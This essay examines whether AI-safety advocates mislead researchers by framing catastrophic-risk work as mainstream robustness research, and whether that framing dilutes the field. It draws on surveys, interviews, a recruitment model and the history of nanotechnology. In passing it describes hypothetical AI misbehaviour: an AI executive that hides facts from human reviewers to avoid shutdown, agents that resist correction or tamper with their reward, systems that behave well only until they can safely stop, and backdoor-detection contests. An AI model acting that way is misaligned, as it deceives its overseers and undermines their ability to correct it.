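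The website version is harder to judge. The facts were available before anyone booked a flight, so Larkfield can say nobody had to be misled. But most people don't investigate who is paying for their hotel room, and an organiser who counts on that is taking advantage of it. It seems reasonable to expect a professor accepting a large grant to check more carefully than a second-year student accepting a free trip, so the same link could be adequate disclosure for the professor but not for the student.

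The first-paragraph version makes the motive clear but omits the evening session. A researcher could read it, decide that Larkfield has an odd reason for funding a good workshop, and still be annoyed to find a recruiter at dinner. Adding a sentence about the fellowships would fix this. If Larkfield dropped the session and had no other plans for the guests, even the silent invitation would not be a bait-and-switch, though guests might have liked to know about the sponsor.

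An organiser who thinks that invitees don't care about the motive could test this by sending half of them the website version and the other half the first-paragraph version, then comparing how many accept. Similar numbers would suggest that the motive rarely changes the decision, though some who came might still resent having to find it out for themselves. Going by Field's survey, perhaps many would come anyway, but some who think that people overstate catastrophic risks might not want their names on Larkfield's programme.

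Some sponsored content today makes the sponsor's aim much easier for the audience to see. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that ControlAI, a campaign group, paid for a YouTube collaboration that drew 1.6 million views and for an episode of the science programme SciShow that drew 1.8 million. Viewers of a video about the dangers of AI may want to know who paid for it, but they can see what the sponsor wants them to think about.

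### The accidents paper, the renaming proposal and the roadmap

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is mostly not a bait-and-switch. Amodei and colleagues present it as research on accidents, and the introduction mentions both superintelligence and worries about "the longer-term implications of powerful AI". But in the public announcement, Olah called most earlier discussion of AI safety "very hypothetical and speculative", which could have led readers to think the team had no interest in extinction risk.

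Anyone who looked further could have learned otherwise. On the day of the announcement, Karnofsky (2016) published a post on Open Philanthropy's website with the same title as the paper. He wrote that four of the six authors were friends and technical advisers of the funder, and he recommended the paper to people interested in risks from advanced AI, one of the causes Open Philanthropy supported. The site's page *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists Amodei and Steinhardt as scientific advisers and records that both took part in a 2013 conversation about MIRI's strategy. This resembles the website invitation. But nothing in the paper or the posts suggests that the authors wanted readers to give up these problems for different ones, so the second condition is not met.

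Sharkey's 2017 proposal advises other speakers, and whether they commit a bait-and-switch depends on how they follow it. Talking only about car crashes until the listener has joined a project would be one, but showing newcomers the whole scale, with the paperclip maximiser at the top, would not, because it tells them where the argument is going. One reply in the comments, apparently Sharkey's own, makes the proposal look worse. It says that the outcome to avoid is too little funding for AGI safety, and that money is more likely to spill over from work on present systems if people treat the two as one category. A government department that paid for safer cars and found its money going to research on superintelligence could fairly complain. The same reply says that other reasons for the change of wording mattered more.

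The 2021 roadmap, "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety", comes closest to a bait-and-switch. Hendrycks explained that the authors kept existential risks implicit to avoid "needless dismissiveness", which implies they expected that mentioning those risks would matter to readers. They disclosed their reasoning in the appendix, which was available from the first day but easy to skip, and in the Alignment Newsletter, whose subscribers mostly didn't need to be told.

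The roadmap is still not a clear bait-and-switch, because the problems it recommends are the ones its authors wanted people to solve. Hendrycks also urged the alignment community to welcome strong researchers who "happen not to subscribe to effective altruism", which would be odd if he aimed to convert them. But he also hoped that work on existing risks would make the field more receptive to unfamiliar ones. That was a hope about how readers' views would change, and the main text didn't mention it. It is probably fairest to say that the authors hid how much the motive mattered to them but delivered what they advertised.

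### The charge in reverse

The same conditions apply when the audience is people who fear extinction. For example, a donor might give money to "AI safety", or a graduate might take a job in it, believing the aim is to prevent human extinction, when the money or work goes into making a chatbot more polite.

Ngo makes a version of this charge against the AI companies in *What just happened?* (2026), a history of alignment research. He describes work that one might charitably call "product safety" and less charitably "brand safety". At OpenAI, it began with efforts to stop early users from generating pornographic text. He also recalls WebGPT, a project that let a language model browse the internet. John Schulman gave reasons to see it as alignment work, roughly that a model that could look things up would be more honest, and several researchers who cared about alignment joined. As Ngo understands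 it, ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code.

It is much less clear that anyone intended a switch. Ngo writes that most alignment researchers at OpenAI saw the company's product guardrails as a step towards guardrails against extinction, and admits to not knowing who among those behind a similar Anthropic paper was sincere. People who believe their own pitch can still send a recruit to the wrong job by mistake. *A rocket interpretability analogy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts more weight on incentives. It asks how enthusiastic interpretability researchers would be if they were told, instead of that they were saving the world, that they were building tools "which scaling labs will repurpose to build better products". Companies could benefit from the story about saving the world whether or not anybody there made it up.

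One answer is that nobody promised these people anything narrower. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, describe a simple account on which a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms caused by AI systems. They note that this conflicts with how many safety researchers and organisations talk. On the simple account, making chatbots politer is safety work, and a donor who expected something else misunderstood the term. Mainstream framing strengthens this answer, because advocates who spent years telling ML researchers that safety includes ordinary reliability can't easily object when a company classifies ordinary reliability work as safety. The answer fails if a fundraiser talked about extinction to get the donation. Using the term "existential safety" for work aimed at preventing extinction, as some people prefer, would prevent part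 of the confusion.

### People who say they felt misled

Very few ML researchers, if any, seem to have published complaints about taking up robustness and later feeling tricked. Saphra compares alignment advocates to religious recruiters because she is suspicious of their pitch, but she doesn't claim to have fallen for it. Perhaps few people felt misled, or those who did may have left without writing about it or decided that their published papers were worth having anyway.

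Most of the first-hand accounts concern effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and drew many early members through charity for the world's poorest people. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, a hostile article by the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, collects several. Sam Hilton, who had organised local groups, wrote in 2020 that his adviser at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours seemed to have "a hidden agenda to push me to work on AI". An anonymous former employee of one of the movement's organisations had heard people say that global poverty was "just what we do to get people in the door", and found this disturbing. Jan Kulveit, who joined in 2016, was happy to discover that the movement's core cared most about the far future but uneasy that its public material contained so little about this. Kulveit's case shows that people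 can be uneasy about how they were recruited even when they are happy with what they joined.

Weiss-Blatt chose these quotations to support an accusation. Gleiberman (2023) is more systematic. For *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’*, she followed the movement's public websites and forums for four years and analysed 4,836 texts. She argues that phrases such as "doing good" meant poverty relief to newcomers but mainly reducing existential risk to the core, and that the shared wording worked as a "credibility bridge" from the first cause to the second. She didn't interview members because she expected them to be less frank with a researcher than on their own forums. Because her evidence is limited to what the movement published, it can't show how many recruits felt deceived.

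Gleiberman also describes the agenda as "hidden in plain sight", which makes the fourth condition hard to apply. 80,000 Hours had ranked AI among the world's most pressing problems since 2016, so newcomers could have learned about the agenda in an afternoon, but many saw the material on poverty first. The movement's organisers knew about the problem. Techdirt quotes a 2019 guide for members with a passage on "Preventing 'Bait and Switch'", which advised them to mention a wide range of causes even if they spent most of a conversation on one.

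These accounts apply only partly to ML. Someone who moves from malaria nets to AI has to leave their earlier work behind, because the two have nothing in common technically. But a robustness researcher who starts to worry about extinction may be able to continue with the same experiments.

The most detailed first-hand account from inside AI research fits the reverse charge. Ngo recalls Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, arguing in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress on algorithms would be safer because it would leave less unused computing power for a later breakthrough to exploit suddenly. Ngo accepted this. He then heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would add computing power, and concluded that Altman had been lying about his motives. This is one employee's inference, and Altman may have changed his view. Ngo had joined OpenAI in 2021, so the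 argument can't have attracted him there, though it may have helped to keep him.

### What the charge costs, and the defence

A researcher who discovers that "we only want reliable systems" was a tactic has good reason to suspect that "now let me be frank" is another. The tactic therefore damages trust just when the person who used it wants to be believed about extinction. It can also damage trust in people who never used it. In one forum discussion, a participant guessed that people are more likely to meet deliberate deception in the AI safety community than in a university department or a religion. Another, with ten years in the community, doubted they had ever seen any, and the clearest examples offered in reply were the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a group called Leverage. An outsider is unlikely to distinguish such groups from the rest of the community.

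Old explanations for a choice of framing also stay online. Techdirt built much of its 2024 case from forum posts, including one from 2011 in which an influential member recommended talking about "lives saved" in public and letting "hardcore members hear about x-risk". Hendrycks's reasons for leaving extinction out of the roadmap are just as easy to find and quote. Nobody seems to have measured whether any of this has lowered ML researchers' trust, so any estimate of the damage is a guess.

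The usual defence is that a useful problem is useful whatever the sponsor's motive. Larkfield's guests, for example, leave with real results on distributional shift. This is a good reply to the complaint that the workshop wasted their time, but it is weaker when the motive affected which problems the sponsor recommended. A student who picks a thesis topic from the 2021 roadmap relies on its authors' judgement of importance, which they based on each problem's effect on the risk of permanent catastrophe. A student who thinks such catastrophes fanciful might have picked a different problem, perhaps an equally useful one.

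People who value integrity still disagree about what it requires here. Under *What just happened*, an earlier post in Ngo's series, one commenter told people working on AI safety not to "lie or strategically hide your views", and called this the ethics of a five-year-old. Another pointed out that people disagree about whether honesty requires more than not lying. Larkfield's silent invitation contains no lie, but if honesty also requires giving an accurate impression, even the link to the website might not be enough.

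Larkfield can make the disclosure in two sentences of an email. Some people will decline after reading them, and many of those would have been angry to find out at dinner. But the sentences will also put off a few who would have come for the robustness talks, listened to the evening session and been glad they did. An organiser who worries about extinction may see those few as the whole reason for holding the workshop, and so still be tempted to leave the sentences out.

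## Whether researchers who come for robustness come to prioritise catastrophic risk

The hopes of Larkfield's organiser, and of Hendrycks in 2021, depend on the claim that taking up a mainstream safety problem makes ML researchers who do not already prioritise catastrophic risk more likely to do so later.

To count as a convert here, a researcher must have written their first robustness paper before they came to fear extinction. Their new priority must also show in what they work on, or in which project they keep when money runs short. Agreeing in a questionnaire that the risk deserves attention isn't enough. The claim is also that working on robustness caused the change. Many people have become more worried about AI since 2022, including people who never worked on robustness, so a robustness researcher who is worried in 2026 may have been influenced by the news instead.

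### The study that would settle it

A proper test would ask researchers about their priorities before they join a robustness programme, ask the same people again some years later, and do both with similar researchers who didn't join. If $p$ is the share of a group that treats catastrophic risk as a priority, the effect of joining is

$$\left(p^{\text{after}}_{\text{joined}}-p^{\text{before}}_{\text{joined}}\right)-\left(p^{\text{after}}_{\text{others}}-p^{\text{before}}_{\text{others}}\right).$$

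Suppose, with invented numbers, that the share of researchers who prioritise catastrophic risk rises from 4% to 16% among those who joined a robustness programme and from 4% to 11% among those who did not. The organisers would see a fourfold increase, but the programme would account for only 5 of the 12 points. Comparing the two framings also requires a third group of researchers who heard the candid pitch, because a 5-point gain from robustness is a poor result if the candid pitch produces a 10-point gain.

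If 5% of the comparison group and 15% of the recruits ended up prioritising catastrophic risk, the study would need about 140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Nobody seems to have published anything like this. Ash Jafari reviewed several surveys of researchers and students in *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* and warned that none was a randomised controlled study. In the comments, an organiser of research events called Alignment Jams offered to privately share surveys of participants' attitudes before and after two events, and a survey that in effect asked 70 people "what converted you". Those are the right questions, but the organiser didn't mention a comparison group. Field's survey randomised what people read, but measured their opinions straight afterwards.

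Repeated surveys of the whole field can't show whether individual researchers changed their priorities. According to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, 69% of respondents wanted society to give safety research more priority, up from 49% in 2016. The two surveys did not track the same people, so the figure could have risen without anyone changing their mind, if newer researchers arrived with different views.

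### What happened after people heard the argument

The closest evidence comes from people who explained catastrophic AI risk to ML researchers and then tried to find out whether it made a difference. In *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety*, Marius Hobbhahn (2022) describes between 100 and 200 conversations, from short chats at a poster to invited talks, that he had during his master's and doctorate in Germany. Most were with doctoral students. He recommends opening with a technical problem, such as uncontrollability or interpretability, because people took him less seriously when he began with extinction. He also found it useful to send them "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety".

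This made for good conversations. Most people were more open than Hobbhahn had expected, and many asked how they could contribute. But even those who agreed that the problem was very big "rarely change their actions". They were often more interested in redescribing their existing topic to sound like safety than in changing it much. Hobbhahn thought this understandable, since doctoral students have to publish and switching to safety might not lead to papers. Professors and postdocs were the most dismissive, though he had spoken to only a handful of professors.

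In a review of the post about a year later, Hobbhahn guessed that "probably still less than 1 in 10" people meaningfully changed what they did after hearing the arguments. But by then he was talking mainly to lawmakers, journalists and members of civil society, and had spoken to few academics that year. His only estimate for academics is "rarely", which is one person's impression, though he did know of some who had gone into AI safety because of their conversations with him.

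Hobbhahn's method doesn't quite test mainstream framing either. He told a commenter that many of the conversations turned to extinction after about half an hour, so much of his audience heard a technical opening and then the candid case in one sitting. The conversion claim, however, is about how years of technical work change a researcher's priorities.

Better data come from Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher, who interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. Nearly all were chosen from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML the year before. Gates put the catastrophic case fairly directly, asking them to imagine an AI chief executive that is told to maximise profit, notices that its plans fail whenever someone shuts it down, and so starts leaving inconvenient facts out of the memos it writes for human approval. Of the 95 people who responded to the alignment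 argument, 55 called it valid at some point in the interview.

Five to six months later Gates wrote to 86 of them, and 82 replied. The *Retrospective on the AI Safety Field Building Hub* reports that 42 of the 82 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had caused them to take new action in their work.

The 15% is probably the best available figure for changed behaviour among ordinary ML researchers, but it comes from a yes-or-no question, so "new action" could mean anything from reading a paper to changing fields, and there was no comparison group. During the interviews, 13 people said they might be interested in alignment research, usually on condition that they could learn more or find a specific problem to work on, but none of them later reported a new action. The 12 people who did report one had all either said no to such work or given no answer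 about it.

The "lasting effect" is also hard to interpret, because the question didn't ask which way beliefs had moved. People who had accepted the alignment argument reported a lasting effect less often than people who hadn't. Perhaps those who accepted it had little left to learn, or perhaps some of those who didn't remembered an interesting conversation but were as sceptical as before.

One result from Gates's interviews could support the conversion claim. Gates's team classified 17 interviewees as working on near-term safety and related subjects, such as robustness, privacy, fairness and interpretability. About 14 of them called the alignment argument valid, compared with fewer than half of the computer vision researchers. Working on respectable safety problems may have made the argument easier to accept, but people who already found it plausible may have been drawn to those problems.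 The category also included anyone who worked on long-term safety.

Accepting the alignment argument made little difference to whether interviewees wanted to work on alignment. Among the 50 who answered both questions, 32% of those who accepted the argument were interested in alignment research or already doing it, against 31% of those who rejected it. Gates tended not to ask sceptics about working on alignment, to avoid annoying them, so the sceptics in this comparison were probably friendlier than most. Some interviewees who said they were already working on safety meant near-term safety. A robustness researcher who thinks of safety this way may feel they have done their part, which would make them less likely to come to prioritise catastrophic risk.

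A commenter on Hobbhahn's post described a similar obstacle. Many of their colleagues who worried about AI were busy with current misuse, such as sexual images of children or deepfakes of real people. The commenter thought those risks were real and urgent, and that it was hard to stop working on them and move straight to existential risk.

Gates next asked researchers to read about AI safety for about five hours and answer questions on the material. Gates judged that of the 28 who finished the pilot, 8 were at least "pretty interested" in alignment afterwards and 2 were actively aggravated. Gates wrote that "this ratio is not great" and admitted to not having done a proper impact assessment.

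Arkose, the organisation Gates had planned as a successor, went back to conversation, holding calls with 311 ML professionals between December 2023 and June 2025. It had found 179 of them by emailing people whose papers had been accepted at the main conferences. The calls lasted 37 minutes on average and covered existential risk, research directions close to the person's own work, and jobs or grants. When asked about its pitch, Arkose said it often stressed "the simple legitimacy of the work", meaning that people could publish it at top conferences and get funding for it. The calls mixed the two framings, so the results can't show which one worked.

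Of the 311 people who had a call with Arkose, only 52% gave feedback, and 78% of those said the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. That is about 126 people, or four in ten of the total. They were an unusually willing group to begin with, since only 2.3% of the professionals Arkose wrote to responded. Accelerated involvement also need not mean that the call changed someone's priorities. Arkose considered it a great outcome to bring a professor's involvement forward by one to three months, even if the professor would have become involved anyway. Arkose also surveyed people after six months and reported that they had taken a variety of concrete steps, but it kept individual outcomes private. It closed in 2025 for lack of funding.

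### Grants, courses and competitions

Conversations last an hour at most, so if contact with mainstream safety work changes priorities slowly, the effect should be easier to find among people who were funded to do that work for years.

The obvious group to follow is the researchers the Future of Life Institute funded in 2015. Elon Musk had given the institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, and the programme funded 37 projects. According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*, the call for proposals asked for projects that would make AI systems "robust and beneficial". This was a mainstream framing, though the people paying for the research were worried about larger risks.

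Two years later, Open Philanthropy, another of the funders, reviewed the programme. Its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) counts 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended. Open Philanthropy thought the programme had probably made safety research look more legitimate and prompted researchers in neighbouring fields to consider what they might do on safety, but it was unsure how large these benefits were. These findings do not measure what the grantees cared about before or after the programme.

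According to Open Philanthropy's review, eight of the grants went to people or organisations in the effective altruism community who would probably have pursued similar projects anyway. That leaves at most 29 of the 37 projects whose leaders could have been converted. Open Philanthropy had also become more concerned about proposals that mention safety but continue whatever the researchers were already doing. It doesn't say how many projects it had in mind, and it mostly avoided naming projects to protect reputations. Five years later, Hobbhahn noticed doctoral students presenting their existing work as safety research in the same way.

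The competition accidentally produced a small comparison group. Dario Amodei, who sat on the review panel, argued for 11 proposals to go through to the second round, and 10 did. Four of those won grants, and the panel rejected another four. Someone could have asked both groups of researchers in 2020, and again today, what they think is most important to work on, but no such follow-up appears to exist. Eight proposals are far too few to settle anything, though including the other finalists would have enlarged the sample.

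In the summer of 2022, the Center for AI Safety ran a ten-week online course, mostly for undergraduates. Woodside's *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective* reports that 44 of the 63 graduates said the course had made them think AI safety was a more important problem, and only one thought it less important. That is a much stronger shift than any Gates found. However, another 41 students had dropped out and didn't take the survey. If none of them changed their minds, the share falls from 70% to 42%.

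The course is also weak evidence about people who come for robustness. The Center advertised it on the Effective Altruism Forum, on LessWrong and through effective altruism groups, so many applicants already knew the extinction argument. The readings included Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, which is very candid about extinction risk. Woodside planned to survey students the following spring about what they went on to do, and called this "the real test of our program", but the results don't seem to be public.

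The only numbers available for the Center's competitions are assumptions. The Center held a contest to detect trojans (also called backdoors) and later commissioned estimates of how much good its programmes for professionals had done. The analysts assumed that 2% of the research done by the scientists, professors and doctoral students who entered would shift afterwards towards relevant work on trojans. They assumed a very slight shift for people who attended the Center's NeurIPS workshop. They said that these figures were inputs to a model, and suggested tracking what participants worked on before and after. Even if someone confirmed the 2%, it would show only a change of topic, which entrants could make because they enjoyed the contest, without coming to prioritise catastrophic risk.

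### How today's safety researchers came in

Another approach is to ask people who already prioritise catastrophic risk how they got there. Asya's *The case for AI safety capacity building work* reports a 2023 survey in which Coefficient Giving asked 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, to name the four most important influences on their careers.

| Influence | Share who named it |
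|---|---|
| A university group | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 11% |
| Nick Bostrom's writing | 4% |
| MATS | 2% |

The published list includes influences named by as few as five people, but no robustness paper, workshop or benchmark. Most entries come from effective altruism or from writers who discuss existential risk openly. Asya also tells the stories of eight people whose work Asya considers important. One began with *Superintelligence*, one with *The Precipice* (a book about existential risk), one with LessWrong, and others with effective altruism or a belief since childhood or high school that powerful AI was coming. None describes starting in mainstream robustness research and later coming to worry about extinction.

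This is evidence against robustness having been a major route into the field, but it isn't very strong. Coefficient Giving ran the survey to evaluate its own grants and sampled people in the circles it funds, where university groups and 80,000 Hours are bound to be common influences. Many respondents worked in policy or ran programmes and would never have written a robustness paper. The published list also seems to leave out personal influences, so it wouldn't include an adviser who steered a student from adversarial examples to alignment.

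The survey also measures the wrong proportion. It gives the share of worried people who came through a given route, whereas the conversion claim is about the share of people taking that route who become worried. These can differ widely. If 2,000 people entered robustness research and 100 of them converted, the conversion rate would be 5%, but those 100 would make up only 1% of a survey of 10,000 worried people.

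Robustness researchers who seem to have been converted to worrying about extinction often worried about it before they entered the field. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people take up robustness, 10 of whom already fear extinction, and that 5 of the other 90 come to fear it later. An observer who counts 15 worried researchers five years on may put the conversion rate at 15%, nearly three times the true figure of 5 in 90.

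The clearest examples are researchers who wrote the best-known mainstream papers. Dario Amodei had helped to choose safety projects for the Future of Life Institute the year before "Concrete Problems" came out. Paul Christiano was one of the institute's grantees, according to its *2016 Annual Report* (2017). Jacob Steinhardt was another. The institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* lists a recommended $88,050 under his name for a summer programme in "applied rationality", an unusual project for a doctoral student in ML. Dan Hendrycks became known for work on robustness, but when he was a second-year student Open Philanthropy already described that work as following from his aim of finding the components of safe AI. All four later worked on or spoke about catastrophic risk. Their careers show only that people who are already worried can do respected technical work, which nobody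 disputes.

Hobbhahn's own CV is misleading about how he came to AI safety. He studied machine learning to prepare for safety work, after someone handed him *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015. A reader of his CV would take him for an ML researcher who drifted into safety. He did a master's degree and then started a doctorate in machine learning, worked on safety on the side from 2022, and founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception.

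Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are better examples of established researchers whose priorities changed. But robustness work didn't lead them to change, and both spoke out after AI had begun to improve very fast. If progress in AI is what changes people's minds, it will change everyone's, including robustness researchers'.

### A model of recruitment

Even a low conversion rate could justify mainstream framing if it attracted enough people. A simple model makes the trade-off explicit. Suppose a pitch brings in $N$ recruits, a fraction $c$ of whom come to prioritise catastrophic risk. Count the work of a converted recruit as 1, and let $r$ be the value of an unconverted recruit's work relative to that, judged by how much it reduces catastrophic risk. The total value of the pitch is

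$$V=N\left[c+(1-c)\,r\right].$$

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a recruit who prioritises catastrophic risk counts as 1 and any other recruit counts as $r$. A mainstream pitch attracts 100 recruits, a tenth of whom come to prioritise catastrophic risk, so its total value is $10+90r$. A candid pitch attracts only 20, but 60% of them prioritise catastrophic risk, so its total value is $12+8r$. The two are equal when $82r=2$, or $r\approx0.024$.

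So the mainstream pitch is better if an unconverted researcher's work is worth more than about a fortieth of a converted one's. At $r=0.1$ it leads by 19 to 12.8. At $r=0$ the candid pitch leads by 12 to 10, and its lead grows quickly if $r$ is negative because unconverted recruits mostly speed up AI. At $r=-0.1$ the 100 mainstream recruits are together worth 1, and the 20 candid ones 11.2. The value of $r$ depends mainly on how much ordinary safety work would help against the failures people fear, and how much it makes AI more capable.

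A break-even point as low as 0.024 seems to favour the mainstream pitch, but it moves a lot when the other numbers change:

| Mainstream pitch | Candid pitch | Mainstream wins if $r$ is above |
|---|---|---|
| 100 recruits, $c=0.10$ | 20 recruits, $c=0.60$ | 0.024 |
| 100 recruits, $c=0.05$ | 20 recruits, $c=0.60$ | 0.080 |
| 100 recruits, $c=0.15$ | 20 recruits, $c=0.60$ | −0.039 |
| 100 recruits, $c=0.10$ | 40 recruits, $c=0.60$ | 0.189 |

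If 15% of the researchers who come for robustness come to prioritise catastrophic risk, the mainstream framing does better than candid messaging even if the rest do slight harm. At 5%, it does better only if the work of those who don't convert is worth at least about a twelfth of a convert's. None of the evidence distinguishes between these two rates. Gates's 15% is the share of people who took any new action after a fairly candid interview, and Hobbhahn's "rarely" is consistent with either rate.

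The selection problem affects the model too, because $c$ should include only people whom the pitch changed or brought in. A candid invitation probably appeals most to researchers who already fear extinction. If 6 of its 12 committed recruits would have found the field without it, the candid pitch adds only $6+8r$, and the mainstream one wins unless $r$ falls below about −0.05. But the mainstream pitch's 10 converts may also have been worried all along, like Amodei and Hendrycks. If all 10 would have done the same work anyway, that pitch adds only $90r$. With all 12 candid recruits counted, it then wins only if $r$ exceeds about 0.15.

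The number of recruits is just as uncertain. Hobbhahn's experience suggests that a technical opening interests more people, but he didn't count them, and nothing supports the ratio of five to one used here. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that work on mainstream problems (robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling) grew from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025. That probably means many more people who could be converted, but we can't tell from paper counts what these researchers care about, and some of them surely feared a catastrophe from the start.

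The model also leaves out people whom a pitch puts off. In Gates's pilot, two researchers ended up highly interested and two ended up aggravated. Suppose the candid pitch annoys 10 researchers for every 20 it recruits, and each of them later does a tenth as much harm as a convert does good, for instance by reviewing safety papers harshly. The candid pitch's value then falls by 1, which halves the break-even point to 0.012. A mainstream pitch can also put people off, if recruits come to see it as a bait-and-switch.

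## Whether mainstream framings dilute the research agenda

In the recruitment model, the choice between the two pitches depended on $r$, the value of a researcher who never comes to prioritise catastrophic risk. Critics of mainstream framing suspect that $r$ is close to zero or negative for much of what people now call AI safety. They call this dilution because the label has grown to cover work that doesn't serve its founders' purpose.

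A falling share of relevant work isn't harmful in itself. If, to use invented numbers, a field publishes 100 papers a year and 60 bear on preventing catastrophe, and ten years later it publishes 2,000 and 200 do, the share has dropped from 60% to 10% but the amount of useful work has more than tripled. The falling share does harm when people rely on the "AI safety" label to make decisions. A donor who spreads $10 million evenly across work with that label used to buy $6 million of the work they wanted and now buys $1 million. A minister who hears that safety research has grown twentyfold may conclude that researchers are adequately addressing the problem.

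### How a label spreads

The simplest form of dilution is relabelling, in which a researcher keeps doing the same work but calls it safety because safety has money or status. Some of the doctoral students Hobbhahn met did this. In the 2017 discussion of Sharkey's proposal, one commenter guessed that 90% of robotics could pass as "AI accident prevention", since robots are always crashing into things. Sharkey thought the risk of such confusion was low.

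Easy problems can also crowd out hard ones, because problems with measurable scores attract students and reviewers. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and sorted them by how well people already understand the risk. Of these, 170 test for a familiar risk with fixed prompts or templates, 33 search for new examples of a familiar risk, and only two look for risks that nobody had foreseen. A system that behaves well only until it can safely stop might pass all 170 benchmarks in the first group.

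*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) found a similar pattern in 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as classifiers that fail on mislabelled data. The smallest covered undesirable behaviour, such as agents that resist correction or tamper with their own reward, and included the few papers on existential risk. But the search required a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", so it was bound to catch a lot of ordinary robustness work. It also ended in November 2023 and left out forums and most preprints, where people who fear extinction do much of their writing.

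Neither review shows crowding out, which would require evidence that researchers or funders left a hard problem for an easier one. Many researchers who publish on noisy data had probably never considered working on anything else.

Capability gains can also be mistaken for safety gains. A larger model makes fewer mistakes of most kinds, so it scores better on many tests described as safety tests, and its developer can announce progress on safety without having done any safety research.

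Finally, newcomers can change what a term means. Once most people who use it work on something other than its original subject, they review the papers and write the definitions. Yu and colleagues, for example, define AI safety as any effort to prevent or mitigate harms from AI systems. All 2,000 papers in the invented field could fit that definition, so nobody could object that the field had been diluted.

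### What happened to nanotechnology

The commenter who mentioned robots also called nanotechnology a classic case of dilution and suggested asking Eric Drexler about it. Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* (1986) described "assemblers", hypothetical machines no bigger than a protein that could build almost any object. If such machines copied themselves without limit, they might destroy whole ecosystems. Many scientists scorned the idea, and one critic called it "nanoreligion".

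*Will Small be Beautiful?* (McCray, 2005) describes how this became a government programme. Drexler testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1992 and impressed its chairman, Al Gore. A few years later Mihail Roco, an engineer at the National Science Foundation (NSF), set out to strip the subject of its exaggerated claims and make it a national priority. The official American definition came to be based largely on size, roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, which covers a lot of chemistry and materials science. Federal spending rose from $115 million in 1997 to almost $1 billion in 2004, and the main products by 2005 were stain-resistant trousers and better cosmetics. McCray thinks Drexler's circle prepared the way for this money, most of which went to "more conventional and staid research programs".

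Granqvist and Laurila (2011), in *Rage against Self-replicating Machines*, studied the same period through interviews, congressional hearings, news stories and some 1,000 pages of a futurist newsletter. They conclude that futurists popularized nanotechnology, and that scientists then applied the name to several existing activities and pushed the futurists to the margins. *nano a gigantic label* (2003) quotes Drexler complaining that decades-old work "is now being relabeled nanotechnology". In *Nanotechnology*, Drexler (2004) added that the broad definition had let specialists borrow the glamour of the original vision while distrusting the vision itself.

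So the commenter was right that relabelling and redefinition both happened, but it is harder to say whether they did any harm. NSF's *NNI at 20 years* puts the programme's funding from 2001 to 2023 at about $40 billion, and Drexler didn't think the money was wasted. His open letter *Dear Mr. President* called the short-term work well worth doing, but not at the expense of molecular machines. A reader's comment in The New Atlantis, a magazine about technology and society, dismisses the story of chemists hijacking a coherent vision as a "futurists' fable". If assemblers can't work, as Drexler's critics believed, the chemists improved the field by ignoring them. Someone who finds the extinction argument fanciful will likewise think robustness researchers improve their field by ignoring it.

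The comparison with nanotechnology is imperfect in another respect. There, an exciting vision of the future helped raise money for ordinary science, whereas mainstream framing was supposed to use the reputation of ordinary science to make an unpopular fear respectable. In either case, ordinary scientists could end up controlling the definition of the field simply because there are more of them. But the consequences of neglect would differ. If Drexler was right, neglect would delay assemblers, whereas if the catastrophic case is right, safety research that arrives late may be useless.

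### Two meanings of safetywashing

Scholl's LessWrong post *Safetywashing* (2022) named part of this worry by analogy with greenwashing. Its opening example of greenwashing was a two-acre butterfly preserve that the oil company Chevron maintained cheaply and spent many millions advertising. Scholl expected more people to present their projects as helpful to alignment as the field gained money and attention. One company, for instance, planned to train AI models to use every software interface in the world and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". As Scholl understood the argument, the work would help alignment because it involved collecting feedback about people's preferences. Scholl guessed that it would do more harm than good, but hadn't spoken to anyone at the company.

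Scholl did not think greenwashing is always useless or dishonest. Hotel signs asking guests to reuse their towels probably help a little, and some of the people who put them up are surely sincere.

One commenter replied that they had left a well-paid job to work on AI policy in the European Parliament. They realised they had been looking for work that resembled a contribution to AI safety, with only a strained explanation of how it would help. They thought most people they met in the field were making similar mistakes, and compared this to banning plastic straws to stop climate change. If they were right, dilution leads the people who care most about AI safety to spend their careers on work that is unlikely to help.

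Someone who worked for Hendrycks replied that indirect benefits are often very large and that people are too suspicious of them. Their example was a billionaire who was funding safety research after founding a cryptocurrency exchange. That example became weaker four months later, when the exchange, FTX, collapsed. Hendrycks recommended x-risk sheets, but another commenter predicted that these would only teach more authors to claim their work helps with safety.

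Two years later, a group that included Hendrycks used the same word differently. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) apply it when people mistake a technique for safety research although it doesn't improve safety more than it improves everything else. Scholl's charge is about how people portray their work, so one has to consider their incentives to assess it, whereas Ren and colleagues' charge is about measurement, and one can check it without judging anyone's character. A sincere student who raises a score that merely tracks capability is safetywashing in their sense, while the company in Scholl's example could be safetywashing in Scholl's sense without publishing a score.

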